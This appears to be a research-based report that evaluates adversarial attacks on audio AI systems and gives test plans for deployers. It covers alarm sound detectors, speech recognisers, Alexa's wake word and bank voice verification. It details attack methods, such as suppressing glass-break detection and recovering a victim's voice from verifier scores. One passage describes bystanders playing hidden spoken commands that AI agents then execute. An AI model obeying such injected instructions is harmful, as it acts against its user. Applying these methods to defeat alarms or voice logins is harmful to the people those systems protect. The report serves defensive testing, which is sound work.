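A sound event detector is a more complicated target than a classifier that gives each clip one label, because it outputs a timeline of scores for every type of event. An attack that hides breaking glass from the detector may also cause it to falsely detect a dog ten seconds later, which an operator looking at the timeline may notice. Su, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth*, designed an attack to avoid these side effects. "Mirage" inserts an event and "Mute" deletes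 one.

The attacker selects a block of the timeline, for example the cells for "alarm" between the first and third seconds. Call this block $T$. Write $q_{i,j}$ for the model's original score at frame $i$ for event $j$, $p_{i,j}$ for its score after the perturbation, and $y^*_{i,j}$ for what the attacker wants there, which is 1 for an insertion and 0 for a deletion. The adversarial loss covers only the block:

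$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\sum_{(i,j)\in T}\Big[y^*_{i,j}\log p_{i,j} + (1-y^*_{i,j})\log(1-p_{i,j})\Big].$$

The preservation loss covers everything else and uses the model's own original output as the goal:

$$L_{\text{pre}} = -\sum_{(i,j)\notin T}\Big[q_{i,j}\log p_{i,j} + (1-q_{i,j})\log(1-p_{i,j})\Big].$$

The attack minimizes $L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha L_{\text{pre}}$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight on side effects. If $\alpha$ is 10, a cell outside the block that rises from nearly 0 to 0.5 adds about 6.9 to the total, more than the attacker removes from it by raising eleven cells inside the block from 0.5 to 0.9. The perturbation covers only the seconds being edited, but the preservation loss has to cover the whole clip because these models use context, so a change in one place can alter scores elsewhere.

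Su and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 random clips from two public datasets, DESED (ten-second clips) and TUT-SED (cut into 25-second clips), changing three seconds at a time. They attacked a CRNN, an older design that won a 2017 competition, and ATST-SED, a more recent detector built on a transformer.

They used three measures of their own besides the SNR. The attack success rate is the share of frames in the block that changed as intended. The unintended editing rate is the share of cells outside the block that changed. Editing precision is the share of all cells, inside and outside the block, that ended up as the attacker wanted. The table compares the attack with three earlier ones. ARO is designed to transfer between models, and FAAG, like Mirage and Mute, alters only part of the clip.

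| Attack | CRNN: success | CRNN: unintended edits | CRNN: SNR | ATST-SED: success | ATST-SED: unintended edits | ATST-SED: SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage and Mute | 81.81% | 5.18% | 20.16 dB | 91.77% | 0.67% | 13.55 dB |
| Carlini and Wagner | 91.30% | 12.23% | 12.96 dB | 99.11% | 3.57% | 9.32 dB |
| ARO | 92.79% | 14.56% | 10.00 dB | 99.20% | 3.55% | 7.28 dB |
| FAAG | 76.65% | 2.13% | 19.42 dB | 50.86% | 0.52% | 13.55 dB |

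The main results are editing precisions of 94.56% on the CRNN and 99.11% on ATST-SED, but this measure is misleading. The published rates imply that the block made up only about 2% of the timeline in the CRNN tests and 3% in the ATST-SED tests, so an attack that did nothing would score about 98% and 97%. The first figure is higher than Mirage and Mute's own score on the CRNN. The success rate and the unintended editing rate are more informative when read separately.

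On that reading, the attack in Mirage and Mute succeeds somewhat less often but leaves a tidier timeline, which helps the attacker only if somebody checks the timeline. A burglar facing an alarm that acts only on "glass break" gains nothing from a tidy timeline and would prefer one of the cruder attacks, so a deployer of such an alarm should look at the cruder attacks' higher success rates.

The success rate also counts frames rather than events. Changing 82% of the targeted frames will usually be enough to insert an alert, but it may not be enough to delete one, because the remaining 18% may still set off the alarm if they are adjacent. With Nam's median filter, four frames out of seven are enough. The published averages combine insertions and deletions, so they do not give the chance of suppressing an alert.

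The results also don't show that the newer detector, ATST-SED, is weaker, because every attack in the table was louder against it than against the CRNN. Su and colleagues suggest that the CRNN resists better, possibly because it combines several models, but they allowed each sample to change by up to 0.05 in the attack on ATST-SED and by only 0.02 in the attack on the CRNN.

### Why 20 decibels is not silence

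At 13.55 dB the perturbation has about a fifth of the amplitude of the original sound, and at 20.16 dB about a tenth. *TransferBreaker* found that even 27 dB could leave a faint hiss. The Mirage and Mute figures also understate how loud the perturbation is while it plays, because the SNR is averaged over the whole clip and the perturbation lasts only three seconds. If the original sound is equally loud throughout, 20.16 dB over a 25-second clip is only about 11 dB within those three seconds, and 13.55 dB over a ten-second clip is about 8 dB. At 8 dB the perturbation has more than a third of the amplitude of the original sound.

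Listening tests are a better guide than a formula to whether people will notice a perturbation. Du and colleagues played altered recordings of single spoken words to 200 people. The attacks on that model averaged about 22 dB. Listeners recognized 92% of the altered words, against 93.5% of the untouched ones, and never heard the word that the model output. But 38.5% called the altered clips "a little noisy" and 10.5% "noisy". There is no matching figure for the untouched clips, so some of those listeners may have been hearing noise in the original recordings. A perturbation can be audible and still work, since a person may blame the noise on a cheap microphone.

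### What simple processing does to the attack

Su and colleagues also processed the altered clips with downsampling, Gaussian noise and smoothing before the detector received them. Downsampling lowers the sampling rate and then restores it, which removes high frequencies. Gaussian noise adds a random value to every sample. Smoothing replaces each sample with the mean or median of three neighbouring samples.

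| Processing | Success on CRNN | Success on ATST-SED |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.81% | 91.77% |
| Downsampling | 72.01% | 50.85% |
| Gaussian noise | 80.26% | 80.87% |
| Mean smoothing | 70.57% | 62.85% |
| Median smoothing | 76.48% | 56.76% |

Downsampling nearly halves the attack's success rate on ATST-SED, but the attacker in this test did not know about the defence. An adaptive attacker would include the downsampling in the gradient calculation and look for a perturbation that survives it. Su and colleagues do not report such a test. They also do not report how well the detectors recognize ordinary sounds after the processing, so any loss of accuracy from the defence is unknown.

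All of these results come from white-box attacks on files, so none of the figures measures how much of the effect would be lost if the audio were played in a room. An attacker who can edit the file on its way to the detector could more easily replace it with a quiet recording from the night before. Mirage and Mute is therefore better evidence of how easily the detector's output can be steered than of what a burglar is likely to do.

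### Imitating a different microphone

No real room or microphone would produce perturbations of this kind. *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, a 2026 conference paper by Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, restricts the attacker to more natural changes. The attack can only make each frequency band stronger or weaker by a fixed factor for the whole clip, much as a different microphone or recording setup would.

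The calculation follows the same steps as before but adjusts one factor per band instead of every sample. All factors start at 1, which leaves the sound unchanged, and must stay between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each band can change by up to 10%. At each step the attack sums the gradient over time within each band and moves that band's factor according to the sign of the sum. The attacker chooses only 64 or 128 numbers, depending on the model, compared with 16,000 in an ordinary attack on one second of audio at 16,000 hertz.

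The gradient attack substantially lowered the accuracy of CNN14 and a transformer called PaSST on environmental sounds, spoken commands and musical notes, even for small values of $\varepsilon$. It beat a random search for damaging filters in every combination of model and sound type except CNN14 on musical notes, where the difference was not statistically significant. Training PaSST on filtered examples helped, but it slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered sound and took up to ten times as long.

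These results matter even to a deployer who expects no attacks, because microphones age and equipment gets replaced. But they do not predict how a new microphone would affect the scores, because the attack uses the worst filter it can find for each clip, while a real microphone applies much the same filter to every sound. To assess a particular replacement, a deployer can record the same sounds through the old and new microphones and compare the scores.

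### What a pass or a failure tells a deployer

A failure proves that a small change to a recording the classifier gets right can make it wrong. Nearly every model that hasn't been hardened has this weakness. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, attacked a keyword recognizer built on Wav2Vec2, a widely used speech model, and its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 5.5% at 30 dB. A "fail" alone therefore does little to distinguish a good product from a bad one. It is more useful to know how loud the perturbation had to be, whether it forced a trigger or suppressed one, and whether the error still changed the final decision after thresholding and smoothing. The test should also include random noise at the same SNR, because a classifier that noise can fool can fail without an attacker.

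The deployer's response to a failure depends on who can deliver the altered file. If a bank's app accepts recorded audio, a thief with a copy of the model could submit the same file the tester made, so the bank should treat the failure as a realistic threat. For a rooftop gunshot sensor, a failure is a reason to repeat the test with a loudspeaker. If the weak point is a factory's data feed, the factory should secure the feed instead of hardening the model.

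A pass is harder to interpret, because it may only mean the attack was poor. Mousavi and colleagues show a good way to make a pass credible. They ran four attacks, each with 50 steps and two restarts, and designed two of them around the defence being tested. A clip counted as correct only if the model got it right under all four. Their hardened keyword recognizer scored 79.5% against the weakest attack and 67.4% by this stricter count. They also confirmed that more steps and restarts did not lower the accuracy further.

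Another check is to raise the limit until a successful attack is certain to exist. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the filter attack could erase the sound by setting every factor to 0, yet Dettmer and colleagues found that it did not reliably do so. They acknowledge that their accuracy figures are therefore upper bounds, which a better search might lower. When a classifier survives a limit that large, a tester should suspect a weak attack before concluding that the classifier is robust.

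Even when a classifier passes a credible test, the result applies only to the kind and size of change the tester tried, so the deployer still has to test firecrackers, replayed recordings and masking noise separately.

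## Testing with sound played through the air

An attack that works on a file often fails when a loudspeaker plays the file in a room. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (Yakura and Sakuma, 2018) describes an earlier attack on DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text program, that succeeded every time on files and never through the air. Attackers have since learned to account for how a room changes the sound. A tester who only plays the altered files from a digital test through a loudspeaker will therefore probably overestimate the classifier's robustness.

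### What changes on the way to the microphone

Every loudspeaker and microphone distorts sound by strengthening some frequencies and weakening others. In *Metamorph* (2020), Chen, Shangguan and colleagues measured this distortion in an anechoic chamber, a room lined with material that absorbs echoes. They placed a high-quality loudspeaker half a metre from four receiving devices and found that the devices' own distortion was enough to spoil an existing attack. But the distortion was similar on all four, because manufacturers design these microphones for human speech. An attacker can therefore measure it on one device and expect much the same on another.

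Echoes are harder to predict. At half a metre, the direct sound was much stronger than its reflections, and an office, a corridor and a home all distorted it in similar ways. At 8 metres, the reflections were somewhat closer in strength to the direct sound, and the office and the corridor distorted it differently.

Distance also makes the sound fainter, though this did not affect DeepSpeech, which adjusts for loudness before analysing the audio. But ShotSpotter's sensors discard pulses below a set strength, so faintness would be a problem for an attacker with a small loudspeaker.

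The microphone also picks up background noise, which can drown out a faint perturbation. Chen and colleagues designed their attack for moderately quiet places such as offices and homes.

Timing matters most for suppression. A song and its perturbation stay aligned when an attacker plays them from one file, but a burglar has to align the perturbation with the sound of a real window breaking and can't predict that moment to the millisecond. Delaying a 1,000-hertz component by half a millisecond reverses its sign, so it pushes the classifier's score the wrong way. Sound travels 17 centimetres in that time, so placing the loudspeaker 17 centimetres too far away has the same effect.

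### The room impulse response

If someone makes a sharp click in a room, a microphone records the click and then its fading echoes. This recording is the room impulse response. It depends on the room's size, surfaces and furniture, and on the positions of the source and the microphone.

Any sound is a series of samples, and each sample sets off its own copy of this trail. Write $s$ for the sound that the loudspeaker sends, $h(k)$ for the strength of what arrives $k$ samples after a click, $M$ for the length of the response and $w$ for the background noise. The microphone then receives

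$$r(n)=\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} h(k)\,s(n-k)+w(n).$$

The sum is called a convolution, and the usual shorthand is $r = h * s + w$. If the event is real and only the perturbation comes from a loudspeaker, the two sounds travel by different paths, and the microphone receives

$$r = h_1 * x + h_2 * \delta + w .$$

In the earlier toy example, the sound (4, 3) gave $z = 3x_1 - 4x_2 - 0.8 = -0.8$ and no alert, and adding the perturbation (0.12, −0.16) raised $z$ to 0.2 and triggered an alert. Suppose the sound (4, 3) is already at the microphone, but the perturbation comes from across a room with one echo, half as strong and one sample late. The second sample of the perturbation then arrives as −0.16 + 0.5 × 0.12 = −0.10, so $z$ is −0.04, the score is 0.49, and the attack narrowly fails.

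An attacker who knows about the echo can allow for it. The perturbation (0.05, −0.19) is no larger overall than the original, but in this room it brings $z$ to 0.01 and triggers an alert. It also works in a room with no echo, where $z$ is 0.11, although it is weaker there than the original perturbation, which was the best one for that room.

### Optimising over many rooms

Attackers do the same thing on a larger scale. They choose a perturbation that gives a low loss on average over a collection $H$ of rooms:

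$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{h\sim H,\,w}\Big[L\big(f(h*(x+\delta)+w),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)\Big].$$

The method comes from research on images, where it produced a plastic turtle that an image classifier classified as a rifle from almost every angle. The attacker picks a few rooms at random, computes the gradient through the convolution that simulates each room's acoustics, adjusts the perturbation, and repeats with other rooms. Changes that work in only one room don't help in the others, so the repeated adjustments gradually remove them.

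Yakura and Sakuma used 615 impulse responses from existing research databases. They added random noise at each step and confined the perturbation to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 hertz, which ordinary equipment reproduces well. They hid each of three phrases, such as "open the door", in each of two four-second music clips and played the results from a loudspeaker about half a metre from a microphone. For all six combinations, they produced an example that DeepSpeech transcribed as the attacker's phrase ten times out of ten, both from the loudspeaker and over FM radio.

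That result is less reliable than it sounds. For each combination, the researchers played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and they apparently used the same plays to choose the best versions and to score them. A version that really works 80% of the time has an 11% chance of working all ten times, so a search among hundreds can easily turn up a few perfect scores. The perturbations were also loud, with SNRs between 0.2 and 13.4 dB. In listening tests with 25 people per clip, between 32% and 56% noticed something abnormal, but nobody made out the hidden phrase.

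They also left out parts of the method to see what each contributed. No attack worked without both the frequency limit and the added noise. Without the impulse responses, which account for echoes, the attack still worked for one phrase, but the perturbation had to be about 14 to 16 dB louder.

### From half a metre to six metres

*Imperio* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) replaced the recorded rooms with simulated ones, so the attacker never needs to visit the target room. Ten numbers describe each simulated room: its length, width and height, the positions of the loudspeaker and the microphone, and the reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB. The attackers targeted Kaldi, another speech recogniser, and knew its parameters.

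The results in real rooms were modest. In a laboratory with adjustable acoustics, with the loudspeaker about 3 metres from the microphone, 5 of 20 examples produced the attacker's whole sentence when the reverberation time was 0.42 seconds. At 0.65 seconds, 2 of 20 did when the simulation included much longer echoes, and none did otherwise. The same attack worked for 2 of 20 examples in a lecture room and 1 of 20 in both a meeting room and an office. With furniture or a wall in the way, it worked only once, from outside the office with the door open.

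Schönherr and colleagues conclude that an attack computed for rooms in general beats one tailored to the target room. The general attack brought transcripts closer to the attacker's sentence on average, but each attack fully succeeded with only 6 of 60 examples across speech, music and birdsong. The safer conclusion is that knowing the room helped very little. Preventing people from measuring the acoustics of a bank lobby is therefore a weak defence.

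Chen and colleagues report far higher rates. They computed a perturbation that accounted for a small set of impulse responses from different places and devices, then adjusted it to remove features specific to those measurements. In an office, more than 90% of attacks on DeepSpeech succeeded at distances up to 6 metres, or up to 3 metres when they prioritised sound quality. In most positions without a clear line of sight, attacks succeeded 85.5% of the time on average. The attack still worked against a receiver moving at about a metre per second.

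The gap between a few examples in twenty and more than nine in ten has no single obvious cause. The two attacks had different targets, phrases and rooms, and neither was tested on the other's system. A deployer who wants to know how well attacks work when played through the air cannot rely on either paper's figure and has to measure this on their own system.

### Music that stops a device from waking

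All of the attacks so far put words into a recording that the attacker controlled. In *Adversarial Music*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2019) instead tried to stop Amazon's Alexa from detecting the wake word "Alexa" when someone else said it, by playing music in the background.

"Adversarial Music" (Li et al., 2019) describes an attack on the wake-word detector in Amazon's Alexa. The researchers did not have Amazon's model, so they built an imitation from Amazon's published descriptions of the design. They then used simulated rooms to optimise the pitch and volume of a sequence of synthetic guitar notes until the imitation stopped responding to the wake word. The result was plainly audible but sounded like music. It played in the background, so the attacker did not have to know when someone would speak.

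The measure of success was the F1 score, which combines the share of wake words a device catches with the share of its activations that are correct. The imitation's score fell from 93.4% to 11.0%, and the real Alexa's, tested through the air, fell from 92.5% to 11.0%. If Alexa never woke by mistake, it went from catching about 86% of the wake words to about 6%. Ordinary music at the same volume interfered less, so loudness alone does not explain the effect.

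Of the studies that computed a perturbation, the one by Li and colleagues comes closest to an attack on an alarm. The attack worked through the air on a commercial product, without access to the product's parameters, and against speech whose timing the attacker did not control. The study reports that Amazon updated the wake-word model, which runs on cheap hardware in the home, much less often than its cloud software, so an attack computed once could keep working for some time. An alarm may have the same weakness. But detecting breaking glass is a different task from detecting a spoken name, and a result from 2019 is poor evidence about the current Alexa.

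### Plain noise against gunshots and breaking glass

Dos Santos and Nilizadeh tested how noise that anyone can produce affects detection of the sounds home alarms are designed to recognize. They played sound in a room only for the half of the study that tested Google's Nest devices. For the other half, they trained their own classifiers and added the noise to audio files.

The gunshot and glass-break classifiers were each trained on 2,000 clips and scored 99% on 300 clean test clips, half of which contained the event. One kind of noise was background traffic or talking, 10 dB below the event. The other was white noise at a level of 0.05, which adds a random value to every sample, typically 5% as large as the loudest sample in the clip.

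Half the test clips contained no event, so a classifier that missed every gunshot and raised no false alarms would still score 50%. The gunshot classifier scored 59% at a white-noise level of 0.05, which means it missed about 82% of the gunshots if it raised no false alarms. The abstract claims nearly 100% success at this level, but the results show near-total failure only at 0.5, ten times that level. Missing 82% is still a very high failure rate for an attack that needs no calculation.

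The table gives accuracy without a defence and with each of the two countermeasures that dos Santos and Nilizadeh tried.

| Noise added to the file | Gunshot: no defence | Gunshot: denoising | Gunshot: noisy training | Glass: no defence | Glass: denoising | Glass: noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 92% | 94% | 100% | 71% | 74% | 100% |
| White, 0.05 | 59% | 62% | 99.7% | 93% | 57% | 100% |
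| White, 0.1 | 58% | 60% | 99.7% | 81% | 96% | 100% |
| White, 0.5 | 50% | 57% | 99.7% | 61% | 98% | 100% |

The gunshot and glass-break classifiers were vulnerable to different kinds of noise. White noise ruined the gunshot classifier's performance but affected the glass-break classifier much less until the noise became loud. Traffic and talking hurt the glass-break classifier more. Testing with only one kind of noise would have missed one of these weaknesses.

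Denoising estimates how much noise there is at each frequency and turns down whatever falls below that level. It normally needs a sample of the noise on its own, which a defender does not have, so dos Santos and Nilizadeh used the whole clip as the sample. Denoising barely helped the gunshot classifier. On the glass classifier, it worked well against loud white noise, nearly restoring full accuracy at the 0.1 level, but it cut accuracy from 93% to 57% at the 0.05 level. Dos Santos and Nilizadeh do not explain this difference, which needs an explanation before anyone relies on the defence.

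The other countermeasure is adversarial training, which here means adding noisy clips to the training set. The retrained classifiers' scores are almost perfect but may not mean much, because the classifiers were tested on the same kinds of noise they trained on, with white noise at nearly the same levels. The background-noise tests have a worse problem, because in both training and testing the noise accompanied only the clips with a gunshot or breaking glass. A classifier could get every clip right by treating traffic noise as a sign of breaking glass, and it would then sound the alarm whenever a car passed. Testing it on traffic noise without breaking glass would show whether this happened, but dos Santos and Nilizadeh do not report that test or how the retrained classifiers performed on clean sound.

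The Nest tests were physical but small. The device detected 6 of 18 breaks in quiet and 2 of 18 with background noise. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 23% of the time. The same comparison for white noise (1 of 12 detected) gives about 19%. The 5% given earlier makes the evidence look stronger because it pooled the two kinds of noise and counted only differences in the expected direction.

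The quiet result is uncertain, because six detections in 18 give a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 59% for the true detection rate. Even a rate of 59% would be poor for a burglar alarm.

The glass does not seem to have caused the poor baseline. Phones beside the Nest devices recorded the breaks, and the authors' own classifier recognised every recording they tried. But that classifier only had to distinguish glass from a handful of other sounds, while a product has to run in a kitchen for years without false alarms. The Nest devices may well have needed more evidence before responding, which could also explain why they did not react to recordings.

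The study's file and room tests are also hard to compare directly, because the paper reports an SNR of 10 dB for both but defines it differently. In the file tests, it is the level of the event relative to the noise, while in the room tests it is how much the noise raised the sound level above that of the quiet room (from 60 to 70 dB). The paper doesn't report how loud the glass was at the devices.

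### Playback tests in 2026

Two papers from 2026 suggest that newer attacks lose less of their effectiveness when played through a loudspeaker. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) slightly changes a more abstract description of the speech sounds, rather than adding noise to a recording. One neural network converts the speech into this description, and another turns the changed description back into speech. The attack needs only a publicly available speech recogniser as a substitute for the target.

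The physical test used 100 English utterances from three speakers, played through a loudspeaker indoors and recorded on smartphones that faced it. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words actually spoken, was 7.45% for clean playback and 78.23% for adversarial playback. The clean result shows that the room and the phones caused few errors by themselves. In a separate test on files, converting the speech and turning it back without attacking the recogniser gave an error rate of 6.6%, so the conversion also caused few errors by itself.

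The attacked files had an error rate of about 75% before being played aloud. That test used different recordings, so comparing the two figures gives only a rough estimate of the loss, but the attack clearly survived playback, possibly because the changes are speech-like and loudspeakers and phones carry speech well. The experiment used one indoor setup at a fixed volume, and Liao and colleagues leave other rooms, devices, distances, volumes and background noise to future work. Their attack is also untargeted, so any wrong transcript counts as a success.

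In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that act on a user's spoken requests, for example by sending a message from the user's phone. In the attack, a person nearby plays a disguised spoken instruction while the user is talking. The software recognizes the instruction correctly but carries it out even though it didn't come from the user, much as the Echo speakers did when a television presenter mentioned a doll's house.

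At half a metre, with the source directly in front of the device, the attack success rate averaged 69%. It fell to 28% when the source was at a right angle to the device, though some combinations of model and attack still worked about half the time. There is much less evidence for distances of 2 to 5 metres. One type of attack succeeded in 10 of 12 combinations of model and distance, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating these single cases as success rates.

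When products are compared, one that works poorly can look resistant to attack. In their tests on files, the model that followed the fewest hidden instructions, 27% on average, also carried out only 42% of ordinary instructions when nobody was attacking. It resisted partly because it was bad at following instructions in general. The Nest devices likewise seemed to resist forced triggers because they stayed silent when recordings played, but they also missed many real breaks.

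Liu and colleagues also built a defence that separates overlapping voices and blocks commands from a second speaker. It wrongly flagged none of 200 ordinary instructions with public station noise in the background, but 70 of 200 (35%) with meeting noise, a problem that a test in a quiet laboratory would have missed.

### Which speech results apply to alarms

Apart from the Nest tests, every physical result in this section concerns speech. An attack on a speech recogniser may have to produce a whole sentence without one wrong word, which is why so few of the Imperio examples count as successes. Forcing an alarm to trigger may be easier in this respect than the speech results suggest, because it takes only one label's score crossing a threshold for perhaps a quarter of a second.

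Other differences make the alarm harder to fool. A phone or household loudspeaker reproduces a voice well but cannot reproduce the pressure of a muzzle blast. A loudspeaker near one sensor of a gunshot network will be faint or absent at the others. No experiment described here played a computed perturbation outdoors or to more than one sensor at a time.

Most of the speech attacks don't test whether a burglar could suppress detection of a real sound. Yakura and Sakuma, Schönherr and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all computed a perturbation for a particular clip and played the two together, which a burglar cannot do. Mirage and Mute has the same limitation because it also depends on knowing the recording. The wake-word attack avoids this problem, and a universal perturbation might too. It is an open question whether computed background music can hide real breaking glass better than ordinary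 music does, but a deployer could test it.

### A physical test plan

The tester first measures how well the system works with no attack by producing real events where they would happen, such as breaking panes in a window frame, and counting the detections. If the system misses most of them, it needs replacing or retuning before anyone spends money on simulated attacks.

The next step is to play clean recordings of the same events. If the system responds to them, recordings can replace some of the real events in later tests. If it ignores them, as the Nest devices did, the tester cannot use them to study suppression, because every attack would appear to succeed. In either case, the tester needs recordings to test forced triggers, because an attacker would also use recordings.

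The main tests then vary the conditions that changed results in the studies above.

| What to vary | What to try | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Room | The actual site, and another with longer echoes | Schönherr and colleagues' successes fell from 5 in 20 to none as echoes lengthened |
| Distance and angle | The nearest and farthest places an attacker could use, from the front, from the side and behind furniture | Liu and colleagues' success rate fell from 69% to 28% as the angle changed |
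| Devices | At least two units of the detector, and both a small and a powerful loudspeaker | Chen and colleagues found that device distortion alone can spoil an attack |
| Volume | Several levels, measured in decibels at the microphone | Dos Santos and Nilizadeh measured the noise in the room but not the glass |
| Background | Quiet, ordinary and busy periods | Liu and colleagues' defence failed mainly when other people were talking |
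| Attack sound | White noise, traffic, music and a computed perturbation | Gunshots and glass had opposite weaknesses |

Each attack also needs a comparison with an ordinary sound of the same loudness, as in the wake-word study. If ordinary music suppresses the alarm as effectively as adversarial music does, the system is vulnerable to noise in general, and hardening it against adversarial perturbations will not help.

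Testing two rooms, three distances, two loudspeakers and three volumes makes 36 settings, and 20 live trials in each would mean breaking 720 panes of glass. Because sounds add together in the air, the tester can instead record 20 breaking panes and 36 versions of the attack sound separately at the detector's position, add them in software, and run all 720 mixtures through the classifier. This requires a vendor who will let the tester feed in files. The mixtures are also inaccurate if a loud sound overloads the microphone or if the device adjusts its own sensitivity, so the tester should repeat the most damaging ones live, with real glass.

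Testing a gunshot detection network requires live fire, as in the Pittsburgh tests. The police can fire the same number of shots with and without masking noise near the closest sensors, and set off firecrackers in between. Alternating the conditions keeps testers from mistaking a change in the wind for the effect of an attack.

If a real attacker could buy the device, the people designing the attack should be able to practise on their own unit. They must then finalise the sound before the counted trials begin, or the test will have the same weakness as Yakura and Sakuma's perfect scores. The results should give the success rate per attempt in each setting as well as the average, because a burglar will put the loudspeaker where the attack works best.

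Finally, testers have to disconnect the response before playing the first sound. Otherwise, a successful forced trigger would send armed police to a building full of people holding loudspeakers and hammers.

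## Testing voice identity checks and fake-speech detectors

A voice login has to recognise one person, and a thief may be able to copy that person's voice. The thief's recording has to pass both the speaker verifier and the fake-speech detector, so testing either one alone does not show how often a thief would get in.

### How the two scores combine

Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, describe the usual design of a verifier. When a customer enrols, a neural network turns a recording of their voice into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for recordings of the same person and different for other people. The system stores this list. On each later call it computes a new embedding $e$ and compares it with the stored one, $t$. If the system scales both lists to length 1, their cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries:

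$$s=\sum_k e_k t_k .$$

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers and a customer's stored embedding was (0.8, 0.6). A new call from the same customer might give (0.6, 0.8), which has a similarity of 0.96 to the stored one. A stranger's call might give (0.96, −0.28), with a similarity of 0.60. With a threshold of 0.70, the system would accept the customer and reject the stranger.

Researchers often set the threshold at the equal error rate, the point where the share of impostors accepted equals the share of genuine callers rejected. They can also choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of the two error rates, with a different weight on each. This second method gave a stricter threshold for every model that Hwang and colleagues attacked.

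A verifier measures how similar a caller's voice is to the real speaker's, so it can work correctly and still give a good clone a high score. The fake-speech detector is meant to catch the clone. The table gives invented scores for five callers to a bank that requires a similarity score of at least 0.70 and a fake-speech score below 0.50.

| Caller | Similarity | Fake-speech score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
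| Account holder in a quiet room | 0.85 | 0.10 | Accepted |
| Account holder on a speakerphone | 0.78 | 0.60 | Rejected by the detector |
| Human mimic | 0.55 | 0.05 | Rejected by the verifier |
| Ordinary clone | 0.82 | 0.75 | Rejected by the detector |
| Better clone | 0.80 | 0.45 | Accepted |

The better clone scores better than the speakerphone customer on both the identity check and the fake-speech detector. No pair of thresholds would accept this customer and reject this clone, so the bank needs better classifiers or other evidence of who is calling.

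Requiring callers to pass both classifiers can also turn away more genuine callers than either classifier would alone. If the verifier wrongly rejects 2% of them and the detector wrongly flags 8%, the bank turns away about 10% when the errors are independent, since 1 − 0.98 × 0.92 ≈ 0.098. If 90% of clones pass the verifier and 45% pass the detector, about 40% pass both if the results are independent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 35% to 45%. A tester should therefore run both classifiers on the same calls and count how many clones and genuine callers pass both.

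### Cloned speech and computed perturbations

In a computed perturbation attack, the attacker changes a recording of someone other than the victim until the verifier wrongly gives it a high similarity score to the victim's voice. The recording still sounds like the original speaker to a human listener. The attacker needs information about the verifier but may not need a sample of the victim's voice, which cloning requires.

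*SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) showed that an adversarial change to speech need not sound like added noise. The researchers altered prosody, meaning the rhythm, pitch and stress of speech. Their software generated many versions of a sentence, sent them to a speaker recogniser, kept those that scored best for the target and varied them again. All but two attempts (99.2%) succeeded against two recognisers of an older design, after 848 queries on average.

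A fake-speech detector also classified 113 of 120 examples of the altered speech as genuine. The attack was weaker when played through the air, and its success rate across the study's playback tests fell from 57% at half a metre to 30% at 2 metres. It still did better at both distances than two older attacks that added noise.

An attack aimed only at the voice identity check can also fool the fake-speech detector if the detector learned to recognise the artefacts of ordinary voice cloning and the attack leaves different ones.

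### Learning a voice from the scores

The attack by Hwang and colleagues falls between these two types. It produces synthetic speech in a voice close to the victim's, though the attacker has never heard the victim. The attacker knows only that the victim has enrolled, but can send recordings to the verifier and see the similarity score for each.

Each score reveals a little about the stored embedding. In the two-number example, suppose the attacker has recordings with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their scores would be 0.8 and 0.6, which are the two numbers in the account holder's stored embedding.

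Real embeddings are much longer, and the attacker doesn't have the bank's model. Hwang and colleagues substituted another speaker model, whose similarity scores typically differed from the targets' by 0.07 to 0.08. They chose 50 recordings with embeddings as unrelated as possible, collected a score for each and solved the resulting equations. The recovered embedding matched the true one only roughly, with a cosine similarity of about 0.31.

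To turn that embedding into speech, Hwang and colleagues retrained a voice-cloning model called YourTTS to speak one fixed text in whatever voice an embedding described. They adjusted the model until the embedding of its speech matched the input embedding. The model also seems to correct some of the errors in the rough embedding, because it was trained only on real voices and tends to produce something close to one. They say they cannot fully explain this effect.

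The 50-query attack makes a single recording for each victim. Against five openly available models, it succeeded 62% to 92% of the time at the lenient threshold (77% on average) and 17% to 60% of the time at the strict one (35% on average). The often-quoted figure of 91.65% is the best of these ten results. The original YourTTS, given the same kind of recovered information, never exceeded 16%.

A slower version starts with a voice, tries small variations and moves towards those that score higher. It succeeded for all 100 target recordings on every model, after an average of about 300 queries at the lenient threshold and 800 at the strict one. Searching over raw audio samples instead took about 6,300 and 13,600 queries, respectively.

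A stricter threshold can stop the one-shot attack, but it also rejects more genuine speakers. In a side experiment, Hwang and colleagues ran English speech through a verifier trained on Chinese. Moving from the lenient to the strict threshold cut the attack's success rate from 60% to 0.06% but raised the share of genuine speakers rejected from 8% to 60%.

They also gave the output to a fake-speech detector.

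| Speech | Flagged as fake |
|---|---|
| Genuine recordings | 8.05% |
| Ordinary YourTTS clones | 55.90% |
| Output of the attack model | 12.55% |

At this setting the detector gives almost no protection, because it flags the attack only about one and a half times as often as it flags honest people. If 10 of 7,500 calls came from such attackers, the bank would expect about 603 false flags and one correct flag. If the verifier's and detector's errors were independent, about 80% of one-shot attacks on the most vulnerable model would pass both at the lenient threshold.

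Hwang and colleagues call this a lightweight probe of one detector, trained on speech collected for a 2019 competition. They suggest that their retraining changed the stage of the model that generates the waveform and removed the traces the detector relies on. A newer detector, or one trained on examples of this attack, might do much better.

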